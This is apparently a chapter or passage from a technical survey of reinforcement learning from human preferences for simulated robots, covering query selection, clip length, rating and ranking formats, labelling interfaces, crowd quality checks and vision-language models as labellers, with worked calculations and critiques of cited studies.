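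However, easy pairs are not always better. In the crowd experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, choosing the pairs with the most agreement did not reliably beat choosing pairs at random, and neither did choosing those with the least. The best pairs may be moderately difficult ones that the reward model could get wrong but a person would probably get right.

### Choosing queries in batches

In practice, the program chooses a whole batch of queries at once, although in principle it should update the reward model before choosing each query, because every answer adds training data. PEBBLE uses ten batches of 140 queries for the walker, so it needs ten rounds of updates instead of 1,400. If each round took 10 seconds, updating after every answer would add nearly four hours of waiting to 1.6 hours of labelling.

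Batches reduce computing time and waiting, but they can waste queries on near-identical pairs. Two clips that start one step apart in the same rollout share 49 of their 50 steps. If the reward models' predictions differ widely for one clip, they will probably differ for the other too. The 140 most uncertain pairs may therefore be near-copies of a few pairs, and labelling one copy would have made labels for the others unnecessary.

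The coverage and hybrid rules are meant to prevent this by spreading out the batch. Hu and colleagues list several other techniques with the same aim, but say these complex schemes often bring little benefit for the extra computing. In B-Pref, the distance measure may have been part of the problem. It compares clips step by step, so it treats two identical gaits half a stride out of phase as very different. Lee and colleagues point out that it also treats the same two clips in the opposite order as a different pair.

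A simpler safeguard is to use smaller batches. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long an update takes compared with answering a question. The labeller can avoid waiting if the program prepares the next batch while they work on the current one.

### When should people answer?

Labels collected only at the start of training do not work well. When Christiano and colleagues provided the usual number of scripted labels before the policy had learned anything, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

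Stopping labelling too early can also limit learning. On two Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained with the true reward, but it stopped improving when the labels ran out, as one would expect if its reward model was accurate mainly for recent behaviour. When Hu and colleagues continued labelling throughout training, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on Quadruped Run it also scored higher. But those runs used more labels in total, so the benefit did not come from timing alone.

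Between these extremes, the exact schedule seems to matter little. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of queries:

- The *uniform* schedule has the same number of queries in every session.
- The *decaying* schedule starts with twice as many and then reduces the number, much like the 2017 schedule.
- The *increasing* schedule starts with half as many and then raises the number.

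Neither changing schedule brought a large gain on most tasks in tests with a perfect scripted teacher and ten runs per task, and Lee and colleagues judge both less effective than the uniform schedule. They suggest a schedule that adapts to the policy's progress might do better.

The number of sessions may matter more to human labellers than how the queries are divided among those sessions. B-Pref's settings for the robot arm include a budget of 10,000 labels in batches of 50, with a session every 5,000 simulation steps. At 4 seconds per answer, that is 200 sessions of just over 3 minutes each. The answers alone take 11 hours, and someone has to be available whenever the program is ready for the next batch. A laboratory that pays people by the hour would have good reason to use fewer, longer sessions, or to have one person label several training runs in turn.

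## How long should the clips be, and what should people be asked?

Clips of one to two seconds seem about right for simulated walking robots, and simple questions are hard to improve on. In a study with 20 people, judging one clip as good or bad took about 40% less time than choosing between two, and the policies trained on those judgements were about as good or better. Ranking several clips gives more information per answer but takes much longer, so it may not give more information per second. The best data on how long rankings take comes from a task with words rather than robot videos.

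A fair comparison between formats has to count seconds instead of answers:

information per second = bits per answer × share of queries answered ÷ seconds per query

If people answer every query, a comparison that takes 4 seconds and gives one full bit of information provides 0.25 bits per second. A question that gives two bits but takes 10 seconds provides only 0.20 bits per second, even though a project would need half as many answers. The number of bits is the most the reward model can learn from an answer, so experiments that give each format the same amount of human time are better evidence than these calculations.

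### Longer clips teach more per label but less per second

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is 15 to 60 simulation steps depending on the task.

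This rule makes sense because, below that length, extra video adds almost no judging time, since people spend that time working out what they are looking at anyway. Above it, doubling the length doubles the judging time but less than doubles the information in each label. If people compare 1.5-second clips in 4 seconds and 3-second clips in 8, the longer clips have to halve the number of labels needed just to keep the total judging time the same, and the finding about frames suggests that they would not. But Christiano and colleagues give no measurements for any of this, so the best length could easily be one second or two.

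The evidence against using single steps is stronger. Christiano and colleagues tried them on the robot tasks, with scripted labels, and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. People compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, so clips also take less of their time for the same results. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues also found that longer segments gave better policies than single steps on Quadruped, again with a scripted teacher.

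Lee and colleagues think longer segments help by providing more context. Their teacher doesn't need context, because it is a program that adds up true rewards, so a more likely reason is that each label covers more of the robot's behaviour. Human labellers have another reason to prefer clips, because a still image of a hopper in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling.

Some tasks may need longer clips. In the Atari game Q*bert, policies trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. Experiments with scripted teachers are a poor guide to clip length for people, because a program can compare very short clips accurately even if a person would see hardly any movement in them. PEBBLE used 50-step segments for walking robots but only 10-step segments for the robot arm.

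Knox and colleagues tested segment length more systematically, though in grid worlds and with scripted teachers. They used 30 random grids, segments of 1 to 20 steps, and between 3 and 3,000 preferences. They then counted how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour. The effect of length depended on how the teacher judged the segments. The table shows the average rank correlation between segment length and success, which is 1 if longer segments always do better and 0 if length makes no difference.

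| Teacher judges by | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.47 |

For the teacher that summed rewards, longer segments clearly helped. For the teacher that judged by regret, the 0.25 was not statistically significant, and the 0.47 reflected an effect too small to see in the plots. This makes sense because summed reward leaves out a move's consequences unless the segment is long enough to include them, while regret always counts them.

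Robot experiments mostly use teachers that sum rewards, so their results may overstate how much longer clips would improve people's labels. The grid-world tests also compared equal numbers of preferences, not equal amounts of viewing time. A 20-step clip would have to be far better than a 3-step one to justify nearly seven times as much footage.

### Which moment earned the preference?

Longer clips make it harder to tell which moment decided a person's answer. According to Knox and colleagues, they provide information that is harder to use but covers more of what the robot does.

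A simple model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose only one clip in a pair contains a stumble, which lowers that clip's total reward by one point. The reward for each ordinary step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a person always picks the clip with the higher total.

- With 10-step clips, the ordinary steps make the difference between the totals vary by about 0.9 points. The clip with the stumble loses 87% of the time, so the label carries about 0.44 bits about stumbles.
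- With 50-step clips, the difference varies by 2 points. The clip with the stumble loses only 69% of the time, and the label carries about 0.11 bits.

A 50-step clip is also about five times as likely as a 10-step clip to contain a stumble, if stumbles are rare. Over many labels, the 50-step clips therefore yield 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 units for every 0.44 from the 10-step clips. That is slightly more per label, but it requires five times as much video. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Christiano and colleagues found with real clips.

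People also have to decide how to weigh good moments against bad ones in the same clip. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that, for the reaching arm, staying at a middling distance from the target is better than being near for a while and far for a while. Suppose the arm spends half of one clip at distance 1 and half at distance 3, and stays at distance 2 throughout the other. If the reward were minus the distance, the clips would tie. To follow the rule, the reward model has to penalise large distances more than proportionally, for example by squaring them, which gives an average penalty of 5 for the first clip and 4 for the second. Without such a rule, some people might judge by the average and others by where the arm ends up, though this matters less often in shorter clips.

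### Rating one clip at a time

A person can also watch a single clip and rate it, for example as good or bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from such ratings and compared them with pairwise choices.

Their method adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the totals so that the worst rated clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. Each rating class then covers a range between two boundaries, and the model's probability that a person chooses class i is

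P(class i) = exp(−k(r − bᵢ)(r − bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

Here r is the clip's rescaled total, bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and k reflects how consistently people rate. With only two classes and a boundary b between them, this simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r − b)))

This has the same form as the formula for comparing two clips, with the boundary in place of the second clip's total. In effect, the person compares each clip with an imaginary one that is only just good enough. With a k of 30, a boundary of 0.4 and a clip total of 0.5, the predicted chance of a "good" rating is 95%.

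The program sets the boundary from the ratings. If a person called 70 out of 100 clips bad, the boundary falls halfway between the 70th and 71st lowest predicted totals. Strict and lenient raters therefore get different boundaries.

Rating clips as good or bad makes it possible to compare clips that nobody has seen side by side. For example, 14 ratings that produce seven good clips and seven bad ones give 49 pairs in which one clip is better. But the ratings don't show the order within each group, and White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for fine-tuning.

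### What happened when people tried both?

White and colleagues tested ratings and comparisons with 20 people with no experience of these simulated robots. Seven taught the half-cheetah to run, seven the swimmer to swim and six the hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the ratings had only two classes.

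People gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per comparison. In half an hour, they gave about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. Ratings were faster because people watched one clip instead of two, but comparisons took less time per clip, at 3.4 seconds.

The comparisons also took 6.9 seconds each, longer than the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues reported. At 6.9 seconds, 700 comparisons take 80 minutes, compared with 47 minutes at 4 seconds. The later study's figure may include pauses and waiting, but it suggests that 4 seconds is optimistic for a beginner.

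Because everyone spent the same time on each format, the resulting policies can be compared directly. On the half-cheetah, the two formats gave similar average results, and ratings did as well or better overall. One of the researchers, serving as an expert, got better results with ratings on both tasks, but with only one run per format. Both formats worked for the backflip, and the researchers thought the best flip from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

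Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. One person's ratings produced a half-cheetah policy with a return below −10, while every other policy for that robot had a positive return, usually above 20. White and colleagues also report that ratings did clearly better among the three most successful participants, but this is weak evidence because they picked those people after seeing the results.

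In questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than the other format, but they liked the two about equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

### How many rating classes?

Using more than two classes may be better. When one of the researchers rated half-cheetah clips using between two and eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues think people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each of eight classes. Each setting had only three runs, and nobody measured whether choosing among five classes takes longer than choosing between two.

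Results with scripted teachers were inconsistent. With 1,000 queries on the walker, more classes worked better, and five or six classes beat comparisons. With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. The researchers suspect the cause was the scripted teacher's class boundaries, which they had set by splitting the possible range of rewards into equal parts.

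Ratings also provide much less information when almost every clip gets the same one. Early in training, a person might rate 95% of clips as bad. Each rating then provides at most 0.29 bits, or 4 bits a minute at the speed in the study. Comparisons can still provide up to 8.7 bits a minute, because a person can usually tell which of two bad clips is less bad. By this measure, ratings are better than comparisons only if at least 15% of clips get the less common rating. White and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced ratings can harm reward learning.

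A numerical score for each clip would carry more information, but it may not produce a better reward model. When Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model on the exact total reward of each clip, given by a scripted teacher, it did much worse on the robot tasks than when they trained it on comparisons. They suggest that the rewards varied too widely in scale for the network to predict them easily. On Atari, where they limited the size of the rewards, neither format was consistently better. People would probably do worse than the script, since the researchers found it much harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons.

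### Ranking clips and picking the best

If a person ranks four clips A, B, C, D from best to worst, the ranking implies six pairwise preferences: A over B, C and D; B over C and D; and C over D. These preferences are not independent. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, so the third preference adds no information. Six independent choices would have 64 possible outcomes, but four clips have only 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits rather than 6.

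Mistakes are also correlated. If a person ranking four clips misjudges one and puts it first instead of last, three of the six implied preferences are wrong.

The standard formula for training a reward model on a ranking treats it as a series of choices rather than as six separate pairwise answers: first the best of all four clips, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If the clips' predicted total rewards, from first place to last, are 3, 2, 1 and 0, these choices have probabilities of 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.31. In a *best-of-four* question, the person makes only the first choice. The answer implies three pairwise preferences and carries at most two bits of information.

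*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to answer such questions, using words instead of clips. People judged whether words were positive or negative in sentiment. They either labelled one word, selected the most positive or negative word from a list and labelled it, or ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. The table combines those times with the number of answers a program needed to learn to classify words with 75% accuracy. The program's answers came from simulated annotators built from earlier human ratings.

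| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Select one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but the total time by only 42%. Selection needed more than twice as many answers as ranking but still took slightly less time. The upper limits on information per second follow the same order: 0.46 bits for a selection, 0.40 for a ranking and 0.23 for a label. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues print about 4.3 bits for their ranking question, but their formula allows 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. They also tested a program that considers answer times when choosing questions, and report that it cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

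### Would rankings save time with robot clips?

The timings for words probably make selection look faster than it would be with robot clips. A person can read four words almost at a glance, and each extra word added only 0.63 seconds to a selection, whereas each extra clip has to play for a second or two.

If answer time is proportional to the number of clips, choosing the best of N gives log₂ N bits for N clips' worth of time. That is 0.50 bits per clip for a pair, 0.53 for three, 0.50 for four and 0.38 for eight. Best-of-three would then be only 6% better than a pair, and best-of-four would be no better.

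Ranking could save more, because people watch each clip once and then give several judgements. If a ranking of four clips counts as 4.6 comparisons, it has to take less than 18 seconds (4.6 × 4) to beat comparisons that take 4 seconds each, and less than 32 seconds to beat the 6.9-second comparisons in the study by White and colleagues. If people needed the 17.3 seconds from the word task plus 6 seconds to watch the four clips, the total of 23.3 seconds would beat only the slower comparisons. The outcome may depend partly on how easily people can replay and rearrange the clips on screen.

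### What answer time reveals

A comparison records which clip a person preferred but not how strongly. Response time can supply some of the missing information, because people tend to decide quickly when one option is much better.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*. A person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. If v is the strength of the preference, a is the threshold and the noise has a standard size of one, then

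P(choosing the better clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The table gives the results for a threshold of 1.

| Strength of preference | Chooses the better clip | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 seconds |

People pick the better clip nearly every time at a strength of either 2 or 4, so their choices hardly distinguish the two. But they decide in half the time at a strength of 4. Response time is therefore most informative for easy pairs, where the choice alone gives the reward model very little information.

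If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v / a. A program could use this ratio to estimate how far apart the two clips' scores should be, as well as which score should be higher.

Recording response times takes no extra effort from people, but the measurement is noisy. The recorded time includes watching the clips and pressing the key, and a person who takes a break before answering seems to have a weak preference. Some people are also slower or more cautious, so the program would have to estimate each person's threshold. The formula uses averages, but most projects collect only one answer per pair, so the reward model would have to learn from the pattern across many pairs.

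Indirect evidence suggests that response time carries this kind of information in simulated control. In a study by White and colleagues, people took more than twice as long to make a comparison as to give a rating on the half-cheetah task. The researchers attribute this mainly to pairs of very similar clips.

### Asking about features, or asking for words

After watching a pair of clips once, people can also answer several questions about it, such as which robot is faster and which is steadier. If watching takes 3 seconds and each answer takes 1 second, one question gives up to one bit in 4 seconds. Two unrelated questions give up to two bits in 5 seconds, which raises the maximum rate from 0.25 to 0.40 bits per second. The answers also help with the problem of long clips, because they show which aspect of the behaviour a person liked.

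The benefit is smaller if the features usually go together. For example, if the faster robot is also the steadier one in 90% of pairs, the second answer adds only 0.47 bits, and the rate falls to 0.29.

Feature questions save much more time when the videos are long. If a recording takes a minute to watch and each answer takes 5 seconds, asking one question yields one bit of information every 65 seconds, while asking ten unrelated questions yields one every 11 seconds. This may be why Torne and colleagues used up to ten questions per pair for a real robot arm folding shorts. One-second clips of a hopper leave much less viewing time to save.

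A spoken or written comment could carry more information than any of these formats. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, saying "keep your back level when you turn" takes about 3 seconds, less than a typical comparison. If there are 32 faults a person might mention, naming one carries up to five bits. The comment also applies to clips the person has not seen.

Turning the comment into predicted rewards is difficult. A program has to work out what "level" means in terms of joint angles, how to weigh a tilted back against a slow turn, and whether the advice still applies when the robot is getting up from a fall. A comparison is less informative but needs no interpretation. Comments may therefore be most useful for identifying which features matter to the reward model, with comparisons used to determine how much each one counts.

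## How does the labelling interface affect time and accuracy?

A better interface can get more out of the same labelling time, but the measured gains are modest. Ten experts produced 87% more training pairs, with slightly fewer errors, when they compared groups of clips than when they used the standard two-clip screen. However, each of these pairs is probably worth less than one labelled separately. In another study, a screen that highlighted details of each clip made people more consistent but 39% slower, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The written instructions may matter more than the screen, because they determine what the robot learns.

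### The two-clip screen of 2017

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues signed up for a time slot, opened a web page and saw two clips. The left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up arrow declared a tie, and the down arrow meant "can't tell". Each answer took only 4 seconds, so an extra second to reach a button with the mouse would have mattered, adding about 12 minutes over 700 answers. The server occasionally ran out of clips, and contractors then had to wait a minute and reload the page.

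The labellers had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", counting only events they actually saw. Under this rule, people judge by summed reward instead of regret, so the coming crash in Knox and colleagues' brick-wall example would not count. The rule should make people's answers fit the reward model's formula more closely, but it also discards what they know about consequences.

### How instructions define the reward

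Each robot had its own written rule. Suppose one ant walks upright at 0.5 metres per second and another slides on its back at 2 metres per second. The ant rule puts standing upright ahead of speed, so it favours the first. The half-cheetah's rule mentions only speed, so it would favour the second. If the reward model adds a bonus for being upright to the speed, that bonus must exceed 1.5 per second of video to match the ant rule on this pair. The order of priorities in the contractors' instructions determined this minimum, though they never saw such a number.

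The ant rule also gave two different criteria for pairs in which neither ant was upright. By one sentence, the better ant was the one with the higher centre, and by the next it was the faster one. Two careful contractors could therefore have given opposite answers, and the reward model would have treated the difference as noise.

Instructions for the same robot can contradict each other. The 2017 instructions for the hopper put movement to the right first, while those in *Uni-RLHF* put a normal, stable jump first and distance second. If one hopper lunges 2 metres and is about to fall while another hops steadily for 1 metre, a 2017 contractor would be right to choose the lunge, and a *Uni-RLHF* worker would be right to choose the steady hop. The *Uni-RLHF* instructions also ask for low energy use, which viewers can't see in a video.

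Such a rule is easier to write than a reward function because the priorities have to be ordered but not weighted. But someone still has to anticipate the cases that labellers will see.

### Where can an interface save time?

An interface can reduce the time each query takes, the share of queries that people can't answer, or the number of wrong answers. In the earlier 58-minute example, where 20% of queries went unanswered, taking one second off each query would save 15 minutes, and making every query answerable would save 12 minutes. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% could reduce the number of labels needed by about a quarter.

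Saving queries can conflict with getting accurate labels. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. That saves queries, but guesses add errors. Asking several questions about one pair avoids this conflict. Torne and colleagues timed their annotators and confirmed that it lowers the time per label for videos of a real robot.

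### Comparing groups of clips

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues replaced the two clips with two groups of clips that the user can choose. The interface works in four steps:

1. A program measures how similar the clips are with dynamic time warping, which can match two similar movements even if one is slower or starts later. The step-by-step distance in B-Pref cannot do this.

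2. The program merges similar clips into groups, and similar groups into larger ones.

3. A circular chart shows the result. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and the segments further out are groups. Clicking on an outer segment selects the whole group.

4. The clips from two selected groups play next to the chart. The user can remove clips or move them to the other group, and then chooses the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.

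Coloured lines across the circle show past comparisons and which side the user preferred, so the user can avoid repeating them. Grey lines show suggestions. The chart does not show predicted rewards, because Kompatscher and colleagues did not want them to influence the user.

If the groups contain m and n clips, one judgement produces max(m, n) training pairs, with every clip in at least one pair. For example, comparing a group of eight clips with a group of five produces eight pairs. An earlier system used all m × n combinations, which would produce 40 pairs in this example, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the policies often got stuck in poor behaviour.

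The program suggests the two groups with the highest score:

score = variance between the groups / (size ratio × variance within the groups + a tiny constant)

Variance here measures how much three reward models disagree about which of two clips is better. The first term averages it over pairs with one clip from each group, and the second over pairs from the same group. The size ratio is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's. If the variance is 0.10 between groups and 0.02 within them, two groups of six score 5, while a group of eight and a group of four score 2.5. The formula therefore favours groups of similar size for which the models agree about pairs within a group but disagree about pairs across groups.

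### Ten experts try both screens

Kompatscher and colleagues asked ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to train the Hopper with each interface. The instructions were almost the same as in 2017. Each session had seven 3-minute rounds, and the models trained for about 2 minutes after each round. The researchers balanced which interface participants used first.

| | Two clips | Groups |
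|---|---|---|
| Labelling time per person | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Training pairs | baseline | 87% more |
| Pairs that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The return is the most useful of these results, because it compares policies trained with equal amounts of human time and doesn't depend on how anyone counts pairs. It was 61% higher with groups, and seven of the ten participants got a better policy with them. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the best policy, with a return above 2,500, raised the average.

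The participants were also unusually well prepared, with 30 minutes of training on the two tools. At the higher rate, a 47-minute labelling job would take 25 minutes, so someone who trains only one policy might spend more time learning the interface than they save. Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. One preferred the standard screen because it had only three options.

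The 2-minute updates also added 14 minutes of waiting to the 21 minutes of labelling, so if a laboratory paid for the whole session, 40% of the paid time would be idle with either interface.

The group interface learns only from the comparisons that users make, but a program can also learn from their browsing. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), users searched through possible behaviours for a real robot, and the program learned useful features from the ones they chose to try. Each choice took an average of 9 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for an answer to a query.

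### Does each pair from a group count as a label?

A group judgement is better counted as one label that produces several training pairs. The pairs share one decision, so if a person chooses the wrong group of eight, all eight pairs are likely to be wrong. Their clips are also similar by design, so the second pair often provides much of the same information as the first. Still, sorting the clips carefully gives more information than a single choice would.

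Kompatscher and colleagues tested this in simulation with three scripted users on six tasks, with five runs each and a budget of 400 comparisons. One compared pairs of clips that the program suggested, one compared suggested groups of up to eight clips, and one chose its own groups. The table shows the average return, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Suggested pairs | Suggested groups | Chosen groups |
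|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 (471) | 1,754 (851) | 2,053 (443) |
| Half-cheetah | 579 (195) | 1,372 (799) | 1,269 (1,583) |
| Walker | 92 (155) | 118 (268) | 603 (642) |
| Reaching arm | −280 (110) | −239 (78) | −202 (49) |
| Mountain car | 18,059 (389) | 18,363 (263) | 18,259 (261) |
| Grid world | 762 (85) | 712 (23) | 770 (31) |

On average, the three users produced 400, 1,209 and 690 training pairs. When the researchers limited all three to the same number of pairs, suggested groups had an average normalised score of 0.00, compared with 0.58 for suggested pairs. This is good evidence that pairs from groups are worth less than pairs labelled separately. Chosen groups scored 0.92, but their advantage over suggested pairs was no longer statistically significant.

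The scripted user with chosen groups also had an unfair advantage. It picked groups by their true average returns, so that its comparisons covered everything from bad to good behaviour, whereas a person has to judge how good each group is from the videos. The budget of 400 comparisons also doesn't account for the extra time a person needs to watch two groups rather than two clips.

The study's headline result, that chosen groups increase returns by 69.34%, is misleading. Kompatscher and colleagues rescaled the returns before averaging them and reported a gain of 41.3% for suggested groups over pairs and a further 28.04% for chosen groups over suggested ones. These gains add up to exactly 69.34%, but successive percentage increases would compound. The figure therefore seems to be a difference of 0.69 in the rescaled returns, not a 69% increase in return.

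### Three behaviours without a true reward

The researchers also used the group interface themselves to teach three new behaviours:

| Robot and behaviour | Training pairs | Time | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah stands up and sits | 601 | 35 minutes | 3.5 |
| Walker does the splits | 616 | 40 minutes | 3.9 |
| Hopper does a double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes | 2.0 |

The times include browsing. For the first two behaviours, each pair took about as long as an ordinary comparison did in 2017, although it was probably less useful. The double backflip took less time than the 2017 backflip, although it is a harder movement. But nobody taught these behaviours with the two-clip screen for comparison, and PEBBLE had needed only 50 queries to teach a single backflip.

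### Showing people what they might miss

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) kept the two videos and added information about them. The researchers first watched 12 people compare clips of a simulated arm moving cans from a table into bins. People found it hard to settle on criteria before they knew what the robot could do. One participant treated knocking over a can as a serious fault until he saw that the arm could pick up fallen cans. People also missed details and got bored.

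The new screen addresses each problem:

- **Criteria.** The program groups clips by their features and begins with pairs from groups that the labeller has not seen yet. Later it takes into account how similar the clips are and how much earlier labellers disagreed about them.
- **Details.** It calculates 11 features, including collisions, contact force, speed, path length, energy use and the angle of the grip. For each clip, a chart shows the feature that is furthest from average, measured in standard deviations. Buttons replay key moments, such as a collision or the release of the can.
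- **Attention.** After every ten or so pairs, the program repeats an old one. If the person gives the same answer, a message praises their care. If not, it suggests a break.

Forty-two people took part in the main study, half with this screen and half with a plain one. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats, and the videos lasted up to 8 seconds.

| | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
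| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Time per pair | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. People with the plain screen were fairly confident even though they changed their answers on a fifth of the repeated pairs. Of these 21 people, 18 ignored energy use and 14 ignored contact force, neither of which the video shows. A screen that displays such features lets people consider them.

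### Is better consistency worth the extra time?

If a person has a fixed preference for every pair and answers wrongly with probability p each time, two answers to the same pair agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². The 79% agreement with the plain screen then implies an error rate of 12%, and the 89% agreement with FARPLS implies 6%. The earlier formula for wrong answers gives at most 0.47 bits per label with the plain screen and 0.68 with FARPLS. Dividing these limits by the time per pair gives 0.040 and 0.042 bits per second, so the two screens are about equally efficient.

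People got faster as they went along, and those with FARPLS improved more quickly, so the extra time might shrink in a longer project. More consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate, though, because a person who always follows the highlighted feature will give the same answer twice even if they care about something else. Lyu and colleagues changed the features, the order of the pairs and the messages all at once, so nobody knows which of them helped. They also did not train a reward model or a policy, so it is unclear whether the more consistent labels would have produced better behaviour.

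Comparing displays is fairer when everyone judges the same pairs on each one. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) did this for robot navigation, with each participant answering the same 25 queries in virtual reality and on two flat-screen views.

A simpler aid, a box for saving an example, may help people keep their criteria consistent. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) added one after pilot participants who were ranking robot movements wanted to refer back to earlier ones. It showed only three movements per query to limit mental effort.

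An interface can also show labellers too much information. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total true reward above the video, as a guide for pairs they found difficult. No such number would be available for a new behaviour. In one example from the paper, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, so they did not simply copy the number. But if they used it to break ties, some of the human labels were partly scripted.

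### Crowd workers and quality checks

A project that hires many labellers has to make sure they all apply the same criteria. Yuan, Hao and colleagues built the *Uni-RLHF* platform for this, and their crowd workers had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Besides the written rules, each task came with five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The platform also mixed in queries that experts had already answered, and it discarded labels from work that fell below a set accuracy.

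To test these checks, the researchers labelled 300 clips from a simulated driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five workers then labelled 100 clips with the written rules alone, 100 with examples added, and 100 with both examples and the filter. Their agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

That figure is probably too optimistic for walking robots. The driving rules can be applied almost mechanically because they put reaching the finish first, then avoiding a collision, then speed. People have more room to disagree about whether a hopper is "jumping normally". The filter also improves accuracy partly by discarding answers. If it rejected a quarter of them, each remaining label would cost a third more, before counting the experts' time.

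The researchers trained policies on fixed recordings with the crowd's labels, using 2,000 queries per task. The table shows average scores over nine sets of recordings of the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms that learn from recordings. The transformer is a reward model like the one in *Preference Transformer*.

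| Algorithm | True reward | Simple model, scripted labels | Simple model, crowd labels | Transformer, scripted labels | Transformer, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL and CQL, policies trained on crowd labels scored about as well as those trained on scripted labels. With TD3BC, crowd labels led to much worse scores when the reward model was simple and better scores when it was a transformer. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than whether people or a program supplied the labels. Each score averages only three runs per set of recordings, and some individual results varied widely. Policies that learn from recordings also tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they have fewer chances to exploit a labelling mistake than a policy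 in the 2017 training loop.

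## Can vision-language models replace human labellers?

Vision-language models can replace human labellers on some simulated robot-arm tasks, mostly those where a single image shows how much of the task is done. These models take images and text and reply in text, so they can be used to pick which of two images shows a drawer further open. The labels take no human time, but someone still has to describe the goal, set up the camera and check the result. Models released in 2026 still miss about two-thirds of the setbacks in robot videos. The main experiments with machine labels did not include a walking robot.

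### From a sentence to a label

Most later work builds on a procedure from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*. They kept PEBBLE's training loop and put a vision-language model in the labeller's place:

1. A person describes the goal in a few words, such as "to open the drawer".

2. The program picks two random images from the robot's past experience. It asks the model to describe each one and to say whether they differ in terms of the goal.

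3. The program sends this written analysis back to the model and asks for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no difference or the analysis is unsure.

4. The program discards the pairs marked −1 and trains the reward model on the others in the usual way.

Each "clip" is therefore a single frame. The questions are the same for every task except for the description of the goal. When Wang and colleagues skipped the written analysis and asked for the number directly, success fell on three of four tasks. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison gave worse policies on all seven tasks.

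The seven tasks were balancing a pole, three Meta-World arm tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. Policies trained on machine labels did at least as well as those trained on perfect scripted labels on every task except folding the cloth. They did better on Sweep Into, possibly because the true reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, even though the robot can push it into the hole without grasping it.

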